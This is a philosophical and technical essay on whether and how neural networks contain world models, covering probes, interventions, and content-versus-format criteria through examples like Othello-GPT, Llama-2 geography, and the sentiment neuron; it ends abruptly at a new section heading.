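# Content versus format criteria for attributing world models to neural networks

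## What it means to say that a network contains a map or a board model

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is an internal structure that researchers take to stand for the entities, relations or states of some domain, such as the discs on a game board or the places on a map. The idea predates artificial intelligence. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and try out actions on it before taking them, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Two findings raised the question of whether networks can contain such models without being designed to. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and reported that a model of the board had formed inside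 it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of cities, lakes and buildings through Meta's Llama-2 language models and tried to "extract an actual map of the world" from the numbers inside.

One network was trained on sequences of moves and the other on text, and neither was given a board or a map. The claims are still disputed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, finds that simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a good deal of the same geography. The dispute is partly about the evidence and partly about the standard it has to meet. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

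The choice of standard affects what we can predict about a network's behavior in new situations. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions across Manhattan but failed badly once researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A network with one consistent street map could have routed around the closures. The choice also affects what we can hope to control, because anyone who corrects a network by changing an internal state needs to know whether the related outputs will change to match.

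Engineers also use "world model" for a system they deliberately build to predict how an environment will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) covers this sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the designers of such a system decide where the model is, so its location is known. In the Othello and Llama-2 studies, researchers have to find out whether the network contains a model and where it is.

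### Activations, probes and interventions

The Othello network, called Othello-GPT, is small enough to serve as a simple example. Each move enters as one of 60 symbols, one for each tile where a player can place a disc, and the network turns the symbol into a list of 512 numbers. Eight layers of processing then revise these lists in sequence, and each layer can use the lists for earlier moves in the game. From the last list, the network computes a score for every tile, and the tile with the highest score is its prediction of a legal next move. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input. For instance, the activation at layer 5 after the twentieth move of a game is a list of 512 numbers, which can also be pictured as a point in 512-dimensional space. Larger language models differ mainly in scale, and an activation in the Llama-2 models has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers.

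Nobody can read a board off 512 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of the world from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 place names from around the world, saved the activation that each name produced at a given layer, and fitted weights so that

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

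came as close as possible to the true latitude. Here a₁ to a_d are the numbers in the activation and w₁ to w_d are the weights, which are the same for every place. They then checked the predictions on names that they had kept out of the fitting. For a tile on the Othello board a linear probe computes three such sums, one each for "empty", "black" and "white", and the largest wins.

A nonlinear probe adds a step in between. The version that Li, Hopkins and colleagues used computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then weights and adds the results again. This lets it pick up combinations that a single sum misses. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are always either +1 or −1, and that tile E6 is black exactly when their signs match. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates black from white, but a nonlinear probe can do it easily. (In the original Othello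 study only the nonlinear probes read the board accurately.)

That extra power is also a reason for caution. The moves of a game determine the board, so a flexible enough probe might compute the board from whatever traces of the moves the activations preserve. Some traces survive almost any processing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that probes beat guessing even on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, which is why they compared the trained network against it. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information can be recovered, not that the network uses it, a limit that Gurnee and Tegmark state plainly about their own method.

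To test whether a network uses the board state that a probe finds, researchers change the activations and watch the output. If a white disc lies on E6, for example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjust the activation in small steps until the probe reads E6 as black and the other tiles as before, then let the network finish its computation with the altered activation. A black disc on E6 makes a different set of moves legal. If the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, the state that the probe picked out contributed to the prediction. Changing one layer is not enough, because later layers draw in information from unaltered activations and partly undo the edit. The experimenters therefore repeat the edit at each layer up to the last.

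Interventions can also produce mixed results. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found internal signals for the passages between neighbouring cells of a maze. Changing one of these signals could make a network trace a route as though it were in a different maze, but switching a signal on worked better than switching one off. A network may therefore respond more reliably to changes in one direction than in the other, and simply calling an internal state causal leaves out this difference.

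### Vehicle, content and format

Interpretability researchers often describe what they find as "features", but the word is ambiguous. In the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams shows that one influential paper on image classifiers uses it both for parts of the network, joined by weights, and for dogs' heads and cats' whiskers. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state or pattern that carries a representation, from the content, which is what the representation is about and so what would make it correct or incorrect. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In Othello-GPT, the vehicle might be a pattern in the numbers at layer 5, with the content that E6 is white. If E6 is actually black, the representation is wrong, although nothing is wrong with the numbers themselves.

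This distinction lets us ask what a network represents before asking which part of it does the representing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) reserves the word "representation" for internal components whose function is to carry information about external things and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. Machine-learning papers often apply the word to any activation. Under the narrower usage, a successful probe finds only a candidate representation.

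Format is how a vehicle encodes its content. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo identify a format by the values each vehicle can take and by how a change in one vehicle constrains the others. Together, these values and constraints determine which operations a system can carry out on its representations.

Three towns lie on a straight road that runs from west to east. A is at the western end, B is 30 km along and C is 70 km along. A coordinate store holds one number per town: 0, 30 and 70. A sentence store holds a statement about each pair: B lies 30 km east of A, C lies 40 km east of B, and C lies 70 km east of A. An answer table holds replies to a fixed list of questions. Six entries give the distance from each town to each other town, with "from A to B" and "from B to A" counted as separate questions, and three give each town's nearest neighbour.

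| | Coordinate store | Sentence store | Answer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for three towns | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| How far is it from A to C? | subtract 0 from 70 | find the sentence | look up the entry |
| Which town is in the middle? | compare the numbers | combine two sentences | no entry |
| Entries that change if B moves from 30 km to 50 km | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The gap grows quickly with the number of towns. For n towns there are n coordinates and n(n − 1)/2 sentences, and moving one town changes one coordinate but n − 1 sentences. With a hundred towns, the move changes one number in the coordinate store, 99 of the 4,950 sentences, and 198 of the 9,900 distances in the answer table. The nearest neighbours would also have to be checked.

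*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between representations, though it is about diagrams and sentences on paper. Two representations are informationally equivalent if all the information in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. The stores for the towns are nearly informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent. Their contents do not match exactly. The answer table gives distances without directions, so it would also fit a road running the other way. A sentence store can also hold a contradiction, such as three sentences giving distances of 30, 40 and 80 km, which no road could fit. A coordinate store cannot, because any three coordinates describe a possible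 road.

But the format also depends on the program that operates on the stored data, which Larkin and Simon count as part of the representation. Coordinates for the towns, for example, are no help to a system that cannot subtract. And a system that stores sentences and rewrites every affected one after each move would look from the outside much like a slow system that stores coordinates. In a neural network, the later layers have to serve as the program. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises the same issue, observing that a map is useful only to someone who can read it and that we still poorly understand what does the reading inside a brain or a machine.

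A successful linear probe does not show that a network's format is map-like. If a network keeps the sentence store as three numbers, the eastward distances from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, a linear probe for the position of B relative to A will succeed perfectly, because that position is one of the stored numbers. The same kind of probe will also succeed on the coordinate store, where it only needs to subtract. An intervention can distinguish the two formats. In the coordinate store, changing B's coordinate from 30 to 50 shifts every answer about B. If the stored distance from A to B is changed in the same way in the sentence store, the network will still place C 40 km beyond B and 70 km from A, although on a straight road C would now have to be 90 km from A.

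Cognitive scientists already argue about format on similar grounds. Female baboons keep track of how families rank within the troop and how individuals rank within each family. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's hypothesis that the baboons do this with something like a tree diagram. Moving one animal in a tree changes its relations to all the others at once, while a list of sentences would need many separate updates. But Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo are wary of comparisons with public maps and diagrams. Place cells, for example, are neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Their arrangement in the brain does not match the layout of the spots, but the pattern of which cells tend to become active together does. If Llama-2 has a map of the world, it too would have to consist of relations among activations rather than a picture.

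### Rival definitions of "world model"

Informal definitions of "world model" mix content, format and use to varying degrees. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that in machine learning the term often means "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world", which combines a content, the external world, with something a system does with it, simulation. Spies and colleagues adopt a definition on which the representations "preserve the causal structure of the environment" as far as the agent's tasks require, which combines correspondence with the world and usefulness. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take their definition from cognitive science: "causal abstractions of the entities and processes in the real world" that preserve the structure of those things. A later version of their wording,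 quoted by Mitchell, also requires the representations to affect behaviour and to come in "algorithmically efficient forms", and so covers content, use and format. Li, Hopkins and colleagues speak of "understandable models of the process producing the sequences they are trained on", where "understandable" seems to concern the people studying the network as much as the network itself.

These differences affect which findings count as world models. The coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered are static, giving a place's location but no information about what would happen there. They grant that this is not a dynamic causal model, only a basic ingredient of one. If a world model must simulate, their map does not qualify. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately drop that requirement. They require only that the network represent the current state of the world and that a simple function map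 the network's internal state to the model.

Mitchell describes a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that sorts models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can also calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. On this scale, it is more useful to ask what sort of model Llama-2 has than whether it has one.

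Intuitions differ most at the bottom of the scale. One could write a program that predicts every board state in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, partly because high performance on a given test may not carry over to new cases. That is a good reason to distrust an incomplete table, but tic-tac-toe is small enough for the table to cover every move sequence, which leaves no new cases for it to get wrong. Anyone who still denies that the program has a model must be relying on something other than its answers.

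Three criteria give different grounds for claiming that a network contains a world model. Under the format criterion, the claim should rest on a simple or map-like encoding of the domain in the network's internal states. Under the content-and-use criterion, it should rest on what those states are about and how the network uses them, however they are encoded. Under the coherence criterion, it should rest on whether the network's outputs fit one consistent set of world states, which an observer can check without looking inside the network. A complete and error-free answer table for the three towns meets the coherence criterion but not the format criterion. Whether it meets the content-and-use criterion is harder to settle, and depends on whether the match between its entries and the road explains why the answers are correct.

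## The case for format: a world model is a simple, structured encoding

The answer table for the three towns gives the same answers as the coordinates, so the answers cannot explain why only the coordinates look like a model of the road. Supporters of the format criterion conclude that the difference lies in the encoding. Tic-tac-toe shows how large this difference can be. There are 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting unfinished games and the empty board, but they lead to only 5,478 different positions, an average of about a hundred sequences per position. A table that pairs every sequence with its board needs a row for each sequence, while a program that keeps track of the board needs only nine cells and a rule for updating them. An error in one row of the table does not affect the other rows. A correct updating rule also works for sequences that nobody has tried.

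The best reason to care about format is that we cannot tell from a test score alone whether a network's good performance will carry over to cases unlike the test.

Requiring only that the information be present would be too weak a test. A sheet of paper listing a game's moves contains all the information about the board, but few people would call it a model of the board, because the reader still has to play through the moves to work out the position. The format criterion limits how much of this work can be left to the reader.

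### The definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg express the idea as an equation and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner steered by a neural network. The world W is the living room. The network receives only a camera image, and the observation function α maps each state of the room to an image in the input space X. The network f maps the image to motor commands in the output space Y. We can split the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers, f₁, map the image to the activations Z, and the later layers, f₂, map the activations to the commands. Then f = f₂∘f₁, which means applying f₁ first and then f₂.

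Let M be the set of positions on a floor plan. There are two routes from the room to the plan. Someone can measure where the robot stands and mark the spot, which is the function φ₁ from W to M. Or the camera can take its image, the early layers can process it, and a probe g can read a position from the activations. The layer Z contains the world model M if both routes give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

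Without further restrictions, the equation is uninformative. We could pick any g, such as one that adds the third and ninth numbers of the activation, and define φ₁ as the output of the camera route, which would make the equation true by definition. A very complicated g would be nearly as uninformative, because it could do the reconstruction itself.

So the researcher has to fix two classes of simple functions in advance, F_Z for g and F_W for φ₁. F_Z might contain all linear functions, only those that read off a single neuron, or small nonlinear probes. F_W is harder to specify, because a mathematically defined world has standard simple functions but a living room does not. For worlds like the living room, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use functions that a person can understand and describe, a class they admit is vague. In practice, researchers ask people to label examples.

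Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it reasonable to count probes that do significantly better than chance, even if they are far from perfect, as evidence that a network does more than memorize surface statistics. When the fit is loose, the network may be combining a world model with assorted rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

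Requiring a linear encoding does not by itself rule out a lookup table. Suppose a network has one neuron for each of the 549,946 tic-tac-toe sequences, and exactly one neuron is active at a time. A linear probe for the centre square can weight each neuron +1 if its sequence leaves an X there, −1 for an O and 0 for an empty square. The probe will always be right, because its weights list the state of the centre square for every sequence. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note a similar danger in the statistics of which words occur together. Those statistics have so many dimensions that a linear function from them to a model of moderate size almost certainly exists for trivial reasons.

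The usual check on held-out cases would detect the table. A probe fitted to half of the sequences would fail on the other half, because the fitting would not have adjusted the weights for those sequences. Capping the number of weights would also rule out the table. A model therefore differs from a table in that one short rule reads its encoding correctly in every case, including cases that weren't used to find the rule.

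### Four further conditions, applied to the sentiment neuron

Even with these restrictions, the definition admits trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude them. Their main example, from 2017 work by Alec Radford and colleagues, is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network contained a single neuron whose activation predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the time.

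| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | the living room | reviewers, their emotions and their reviews |
| α, observation | the camera | writing and collecting reviews |
| X, input | an image | the text of a review |
| Z, inner layer | activations | activations |
| g, the probe | reads a position from the activations | reads the value of one neuron |
| M, the model | a position on a floor plan | the writer's sentiment |
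| φ₁, modelling | measuring the robot's position | a human labeller's judgement |
| Y, output | motor commands | the next character |

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Formally, there must be no h in F_X with h = g∘f₁, where F_X is a class of functions on the input that corresponds to F_Z. For a linear probe, F_X is the class of linear functions on the input. This condition excludes more than one might expect, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain rough linear models of social structure and geography, and by a theorem of Floris Takens, the state of a whole dynamical system can be reconstructed from a long enough run of single measurements.

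The probe for the sentiment neuron reads one coordinate, so the comparison probe on the text may also read only one. No single character reveals whether a reviewer was pleased, so the neuron passes easily. The test would be harder if the comparison probe could add up weights for whole words, with "excellent" counting as positive and "refund" as negative, because this sum would recover much of the sentiment without any network. The result therefore depends on which functions of the input we allow.

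A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output, that is, if there is no h in F_Y with h∘f₂ = g. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. Finding sentiment inside a network whose task is to report sentiment would be no surprise. The review network outputs predictions about the next character, which do not directly state the writer's mood, so its model of sentiment is emergent. The condition picks out surprising models, so it excludes some genuine ones, such as a perfect nine-cell board kept inside a tic-tac-toe program that prints the board after each move.

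A world model is *causal* if the later layers depend on it. It would not be causal if, for example, Z had two parts and f₂ read only the part that doesn't contain the model. A model is *causally complete* if some function φ₂ gives the output from M alone, so that φ₂∘g = f₂. Someone who edited the activations could then predict the result from the floor plan alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT.

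Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's weaker version concerns a simplified aspect A of the output. If h maps each output to A, the condition is h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g, and A must vary across inputs. For the sentiment neuron, A is the sentiment of the network's generated text. Human labellers judged this text negative when Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at one value and positive when they fixed it at another. The world model is causal but incomplete, because sentiment generally does not determine the next character. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider its results unclear.

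Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for some subset W′ of world states. The example is a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Its activations tracked the situation described, but nobody had evidence that they explained its behaviour on other text. For the sentiment neuron, W′ might contain only the circumstances in which people write product reviews, and a claim that the neuron also tracks the mood of novelists would need separate evidence. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. If so, the best argument for the format criterion is somewhat weaker, because a simple encoding gives reason to expect success on new cases inside W′, but we cannot infer the limits of W′ from that simplicity.

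The causal condition also takes the definition beyond encoding. The restriction on g concerns format, but φ₁ ties the model to something in the world and φ₂ ties it to what the network does. Someone who prefers the content-and-use criterion can accept a version of φ₁ and φ₂ but rejects the requirement that g be simple. They may also want more than causal sensitivity, such as evidence that the state helps explain the network's success.

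### Theories of format

An encoding can be simple without having much structure. For example, a drawer could hold 64 lamps, each of which lights up when a particular square of a chessboard is occupied. The lamps are easy to read, and they satisfy the equation with a probe that looks at one lamp at a time, but nothing in the drawer reflects which squares are neighbours. The sentiment neuron has even less structure, since it is one number.

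Philosophers who tie models to format usually require them to be structured. *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022) argues against this view, but reports that the leading proposal in philosophy is that models are structural representations, whose parts are related in ways that mirror the relations among the things represented. Applying this proposal to a network requires knowing what makes two formats different. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo sort the existing answers by whether they distinguish formats by their contents, their vehicles, or the mapping between the two.

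Content-based theories distinguish formats by the kind of thing they represent. For Christopher Peacocke, analogue representations are those that represent magnitudes, such as lengths or temperatures. John Haugeland distinguishes three kinds of content. Discursive representations, such as sentences, have contents that stand on their own. Iconic representations, such as pictures, have contents defined by their relations to one another, and distributed representations have contents linked by association or similarity. Such theories are of little help in applying the format criterion. The coordinate store and the sentence store for the three towns both represent distances, so both are analogue on Peacocke's view, although they differ greatly in how much has to change when a town moves.

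Vehicle-based theories define format by the properties of the vehicles that carry the content. A digital computer has a discrete format because its vehicles come in separate types, whereas the mercury in a thermometer varies continuously. This criterion doesn't distinguish the two stores either if both are in the memory of the same computer. A theory based on the mapping between vehicles and content does better, because it can account for the way differences between coordinates mirror distances along the road.

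Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo propose a version of the vehicle-based approach. They call the limits on each vehicle's values "inner constraints" and the limits that vehicles place on one another "outer constraints". They compare their method to classifying action figures by which limbs move, where the limbs can stop, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

They apply the account to place cells. The inner constraints are the ranges of firing rate that later processes treat as the same. The outer constraints are probabilities. If one cell fires at a high rate, certain other cells are likely to fire at a medium or high rate. Together these vehicles form a partly connected network in which they influence one another probabilistically, which is unlike a printed map. Evidence that the system also handles "distances" in abstract conceptual spaces suggests that place cells may often not be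 about places at all. Requiring a network's encoding to look like a map would set a standard that the best-known "cognitive map" in biology does not meet.

Constraints on the vehicles may still not be enough to distinguish formats. The coordinate store holds 0, 30 and 70, and the sentence store can hold 30, 40 and 70. Both consist of three numbers that can change independently, so their inner and outer constraints are the same. But the coordinate system subtracts its numbers to answer a question, while the sentence system reads them off. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo can allow for this difference because they count only variation that later processes are sensitive to. But then nobody can identify a format from the activations alone.

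### Inferring a format from abilities: Camp's baboons

Neuroscientists sometimes have to infer a format from behaviour before they can inspect the vehicles. The best-known example is Elisabeth Camp's argument, which Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo report in detail, that female baboons represent their troop's rankings with something like a tree diagram. A troop can contain several dozen animals, and within a family younger mature females generally rank above their older sisters. The baboons act according to both family and individual rankings, even when a dispute involves only a relative. They also seem surprised when experimenters play recorded calls in which a lower-ranking female challenges a higher-ranking one.

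Camp infers properties of the format from these abilities. Any individual can move to a new place in the ranking, so the format needs separate elements for individuals. A move changes how an animal relates to others, so the elements have to combine. Camp suggests more tentatively that all of the animal's relations should change together, as they do in a tree. If a family of five females overtakes a family of four, one branch of the tree moves, while a list of sentences about pairs would need 20 corrections.

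A language-like format with enough sentences could encode the same information as a tree, though less efficiently. Camp replies that if baboons had a medium as flexible as language, it would be puzzling that their behaviour in other tasks indicates much weaker powers of representation. A tree explains both their skill and its limits. The primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth had concluded that baboons think in a language of thought, because their thinking is propositional, discrete-valued, rule-governed, open-ended and hierarchical. In a talk abstract posted by RuCCS (2009), a research centre at Rutgers University, Camp answers that a medium could have all five properties and still fall well short of a language.

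The argument helps generate hypotheses but does little to confirm them. A promptly updated list of sentences would produce the same behaviour, and poor performance elsewhere might have a cause other than format, such as lack of interest. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo treat the tree as a heuristic, a sketch that should later be revised using evidence from the brain. In an artificial network, researchers can test such a sketch directly by intervening on the network.

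### Does an unused map count?

Suppose a language model's activations for European cities are arranged so that their relative positions match the geography, but nothing later in the network compares two cities. Does this arrangement count as a map? The philosophers Corey Maley and Fintan Mallory disagreed about a similar question in 2026.

Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations such as maps are the same kind of thing as analogue representations such as thermometers, but with more dimensions. In both, a magnitude in the representation rises or falls with a magnitude in the thing represented. Maley's post *Structural and Analog Representation* contrasts a column of liquid, which is taller at 74 cm than at 73 cm, with a digital display, where "74" merely differs from "73".

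Maley makes this precise with a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. If temperature a is lower than temperature b, the column for a must not be taller than the column for b. Several temperatures may share one height, so a thermometer can have limited resolution. The preserved relation must also be natural. Suppose someone assigns 0 °C to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. We can invent an ordering of heights that this assignment preserves, in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. Maley excludes such cases by requiring the ordinary "less than" relation among the magnitudes.

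Maley argues that we should distinguish an analogue representation from any computations that act on it. An anemometer and the Norden bombsight, a wartime aiming device, both represent wind speed in analogue form. The anemometer does little more than count its own rotations, while the bombsight fed its wind-speed setting into a mechanism of several thousand moving parts. On this view, the unused arrangement of cities is structural, if it is a representation at all.

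In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory accepts the homomorphism but rejects the separation. On Mallory's view, a set of vehicles can have an analogue structure, but structural representation occurs only when computations act directly on the relations among the vehicles. Mallory also distinguishes the dimensions along which a medium can vary from those to which the system's operations are sensitive, and adding dimensions of the first kind does not add any of the second. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* takes one intermediate position. It prefers a definition by the psychologist Randy Gallistel, on which a relation has to be mirrored but need not itself carry content.

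Maley's and Mallory's views are closer than they seem. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation, but grants that in neural networks we need independent evidence that something is one, including evidence about downstream effects. So for a network that nobody fully understands, both views require us to study what later layers do. They still disagree about some cases, such as a network that uses each city's longitude to look up its time zone, one city at a time. This network uses every position but no relation between positions. Maley would count the positions as a structural representation, but Mallory would not. I think Mallory's distinction is more useful here because it matches a difference in ability. The network has no operation for working out which of two cities lies further east, even though the answer is implicit in its activations.

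Place cells show a further difficulty with leaving operations out. Maley says their spatial layout preserves the layout of the environment, while Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo say no such layout exists and the structure lies in which cells become active together. Vehicles can be related to one another in many ways, such as by position, firing rate and timing. The obvious way to decide which relations matter is to find out which ones the rest of the system responds to.

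Mallory also thinks it is a mistake to look for a single format in a language model. Some representations in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, are purely nominal. For example, in some tokenization methods, the number that stands for a word has no meaningful relation to the numbers for similar words. Other contents correspond to directions in the space of activations, and still others to distances between activations. The transformer can use these distances through attention, the operation that sets how much information moves from one word to another. Attention computes a dot product, which measures how well two lists of numbers match, so it acts on a relation between vehicles. In Mallory's account, older recurrent networks lack such an operation because they compress everything into one running state.

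In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) defines a format as the operations one can perform and the things that stay the same when one performs them. One can sort a list but not a set, for example, because only a list has an order. Graphs and arrays have more structure than lists. Klein argues that human language depends on richer formats like these, and that a transformer's stream of activations supports at best the structure of a list. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarize Klein's position as the view that language models can represent complex structures, including causal ones, in formats that are remarkably simple compared with our own.

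If Klein is right, a network could represent a tree or a map without having a tree-like or map-like format, and a format criterion that requires structure would miss it. The argument concerns very simple transformers, and Klein published it as an unfinished draft but stands by its general conclusion. Klein also describes how programmers build rich formats out of plain ones. For example, software can store a graph in simple look-up structures, as long as its procedures keep the nodes and edges consistent. It is still disputed whether training can produce such procedures in a transformer's weights.

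### Simple by whose standard?

The main objection to the format criterion is that simplicity depends on which class of functions the observer chooses. In the earlier example, two numbers are always +1 or −1, and tile E6 is black exactly when their signs match. The same network has no model of that tile if F_Z contains only linear functions, but has one if F_Z also contains small nonlinear probes.

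The problem does not depend on contrived examples. We could take the review network, spread the sentiment signal evenly over a thousand neurons, and adjust the next layer to recombine it. The new network would produce exactly the same text. It would pass a test with linear probes but fail a test of individual neurons. If we instead scrambled the signal nonlinearly and had the next layer undo the scrambling, the network would fail the linear test too. A critic can therefore say that the format criterion measures how well a network suits the observer's tools.

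A relative claim can still be objective, which partly answers the objection. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require researchers to fix F_Z beforehand, and whether a linear function then recovers the tile is a fact about the network. They also see an engineering benefit, since people can use a simple reading to work out which internal state to change and what effect to expect. Neither point explains why linear functions should matter more than others for deciding what a network models.

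A better reply appeals to the network's own operations. The components of a transformer typically begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so the next component can pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read. The network needs the same extra step as a nonlinear probe to compute whether two signs match. On this reading, simplicity depends on how much computation the network still has to do before it can use the information, not on the observer's taste. This is close to what Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo mean by format, and it fits Mallory's insistence on operations.

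I think the reply succeeds, but it weakens the criterion. The amount of computation still needed to extract the information is a matter of degree. An encoding that the next layer can unpack is only a little less accessible than a linear one, so it would be arbitrary to say that the network has no model for that reason. Whether the next component actually uses the information is also a separate question from how it is encoded.

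The network's operations determine what is easy to read from the activations, but they don't help in choosing F_W, the class of simple descriptions of the world. Which features of a living room or a reviewer's mood count as simple still depends on what people can understand. A network might encode, in a single neuron, a regularity that no one has yet learned to describe. If F_W includes only descriptions that people can understand, that neuron would not count as a world model until someone could describe the regularity.

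## The case for content and use: a world model is what internal states are about and do

Suppose the coordinate store for the three towns holds the numbers 0, 30 and 70. If the store is about the road with B at 30 km, it is accurate. If it is about a different road, with the middle town at 50 km, it is wrong by 20 km. The same numbers could also represent the prices of three books or the ages of three people. Neither the numbers themselves nor how easily a probe can read them determines what they are about.

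The content-and-use criterion starts from this gap. If a network models an Othello board, it can be right or wrong about the board, and no fact about the geometry of its activations establishes that it can. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ties the model to the world through the function φ₁, but it doesn't identify the source of an error. Suppose that a tile is white and the probe outputs black. From the equation we can tell only that the two routes disagree. The network may be wrong about the tile, the probe may have misread the network, or the state may be about something else that usually correlates with the tile's colour. Fixing the problem requires knowing which of these happened, because each needs a different repair.

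### Why neither information nor use is enough

According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), philosophers who try to explain content in terms natural science could accept have converged on two conditions. Under the information condition, an internal state must reliably carry information about the feature it represents. Under the use condition, that information must guide the system's later processing and behaviour, so that altering the state changes the behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state represents.

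"Information" has an exact meaning here. The mutual information between a feature Z and a pattern of activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half the sentences in a sample have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so that the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If all the activations offer is a reading that is right nine times out of ten, for singular and plural subjects alike, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The activations then carry about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number.

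Information in this sense is common. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets but also about the ink available at the factory. The measure is also symmetric, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. But a map can represent a city without the city representing the map.

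When several features occur together, it is also hard to tell which one the information is about. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of Meta's first LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They were probably detecting a feature that was only correlated with truth in the original statements, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

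Philosophers often illustrate the deeper problem with a frog. Suppose a certain neural state occurs in the frog whenever a fly or a bee passes, and at no other time. The state is a good sign of a fly but a perfect sign of a fly or a bee. If a state is about whatever it carries the most information about, this one is about flies-or-bees. It is then correct even when the frog snaps at a bee, so the theory implies that the frog can never be mistaken.

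Use alone does not solve the problem. The state makes the frog shoot out its tongue, which hits bees as well as flies, so if the state is about whatever the frog's behaviour deals with, bees are again part of its content. Use alone also counts too many states as representations, because every step between input and output makes some difference to behaviour. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Even a state that meets both the information and use conditions can be about flies-or-bees, since it carries that information and the frog acts on it.

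The account still lacks a standard for what the state is supposed to do. Many naturalistic theories derive this standard from a history of selection. Frogs that snapped at passing specks left more descendants because the specks were often flies, which frogs eat. If snapping at bees did not help the habit persist, the internal state that prompts the snap has the function of detecting flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it.

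The philosopher Nicholas Shea has developed this idea into a general theory, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies to language models. The theory can draw fine distinctions. For example, a frog snaps at anything small, black and flying, but this disposition lasted because it caught food, so a frog that catches a small black flying thing that is not food has failed at its task. The theory also covers artificial networks, because Shea counts learning from feedback as a stabilising process alongside natural selection. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors, so we can ask which facts about the inputs explain why an internal state came to play its role.

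Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network. The two networks would respond identically to every input and intervention, but if a state's function comes from the network's history, only the trained network's states would have a function. This is awkward, because someone who just wants to predict the networks' outputs has no reason to care about the difference. Such a duplicate will never turn up in practice, but it shows that on the historical view the standard of correctness depends on how a network came about, which no experiment on the finished network could discover by itself. Millière and Buckner mention a forward-looking alternative, on which a state is about whatever the system's own error correction tends to make it a better sign of. A network with fixed weights is a hard case for that view, because nothing in it is still correcting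 the state.

### Turning the conditions into tests

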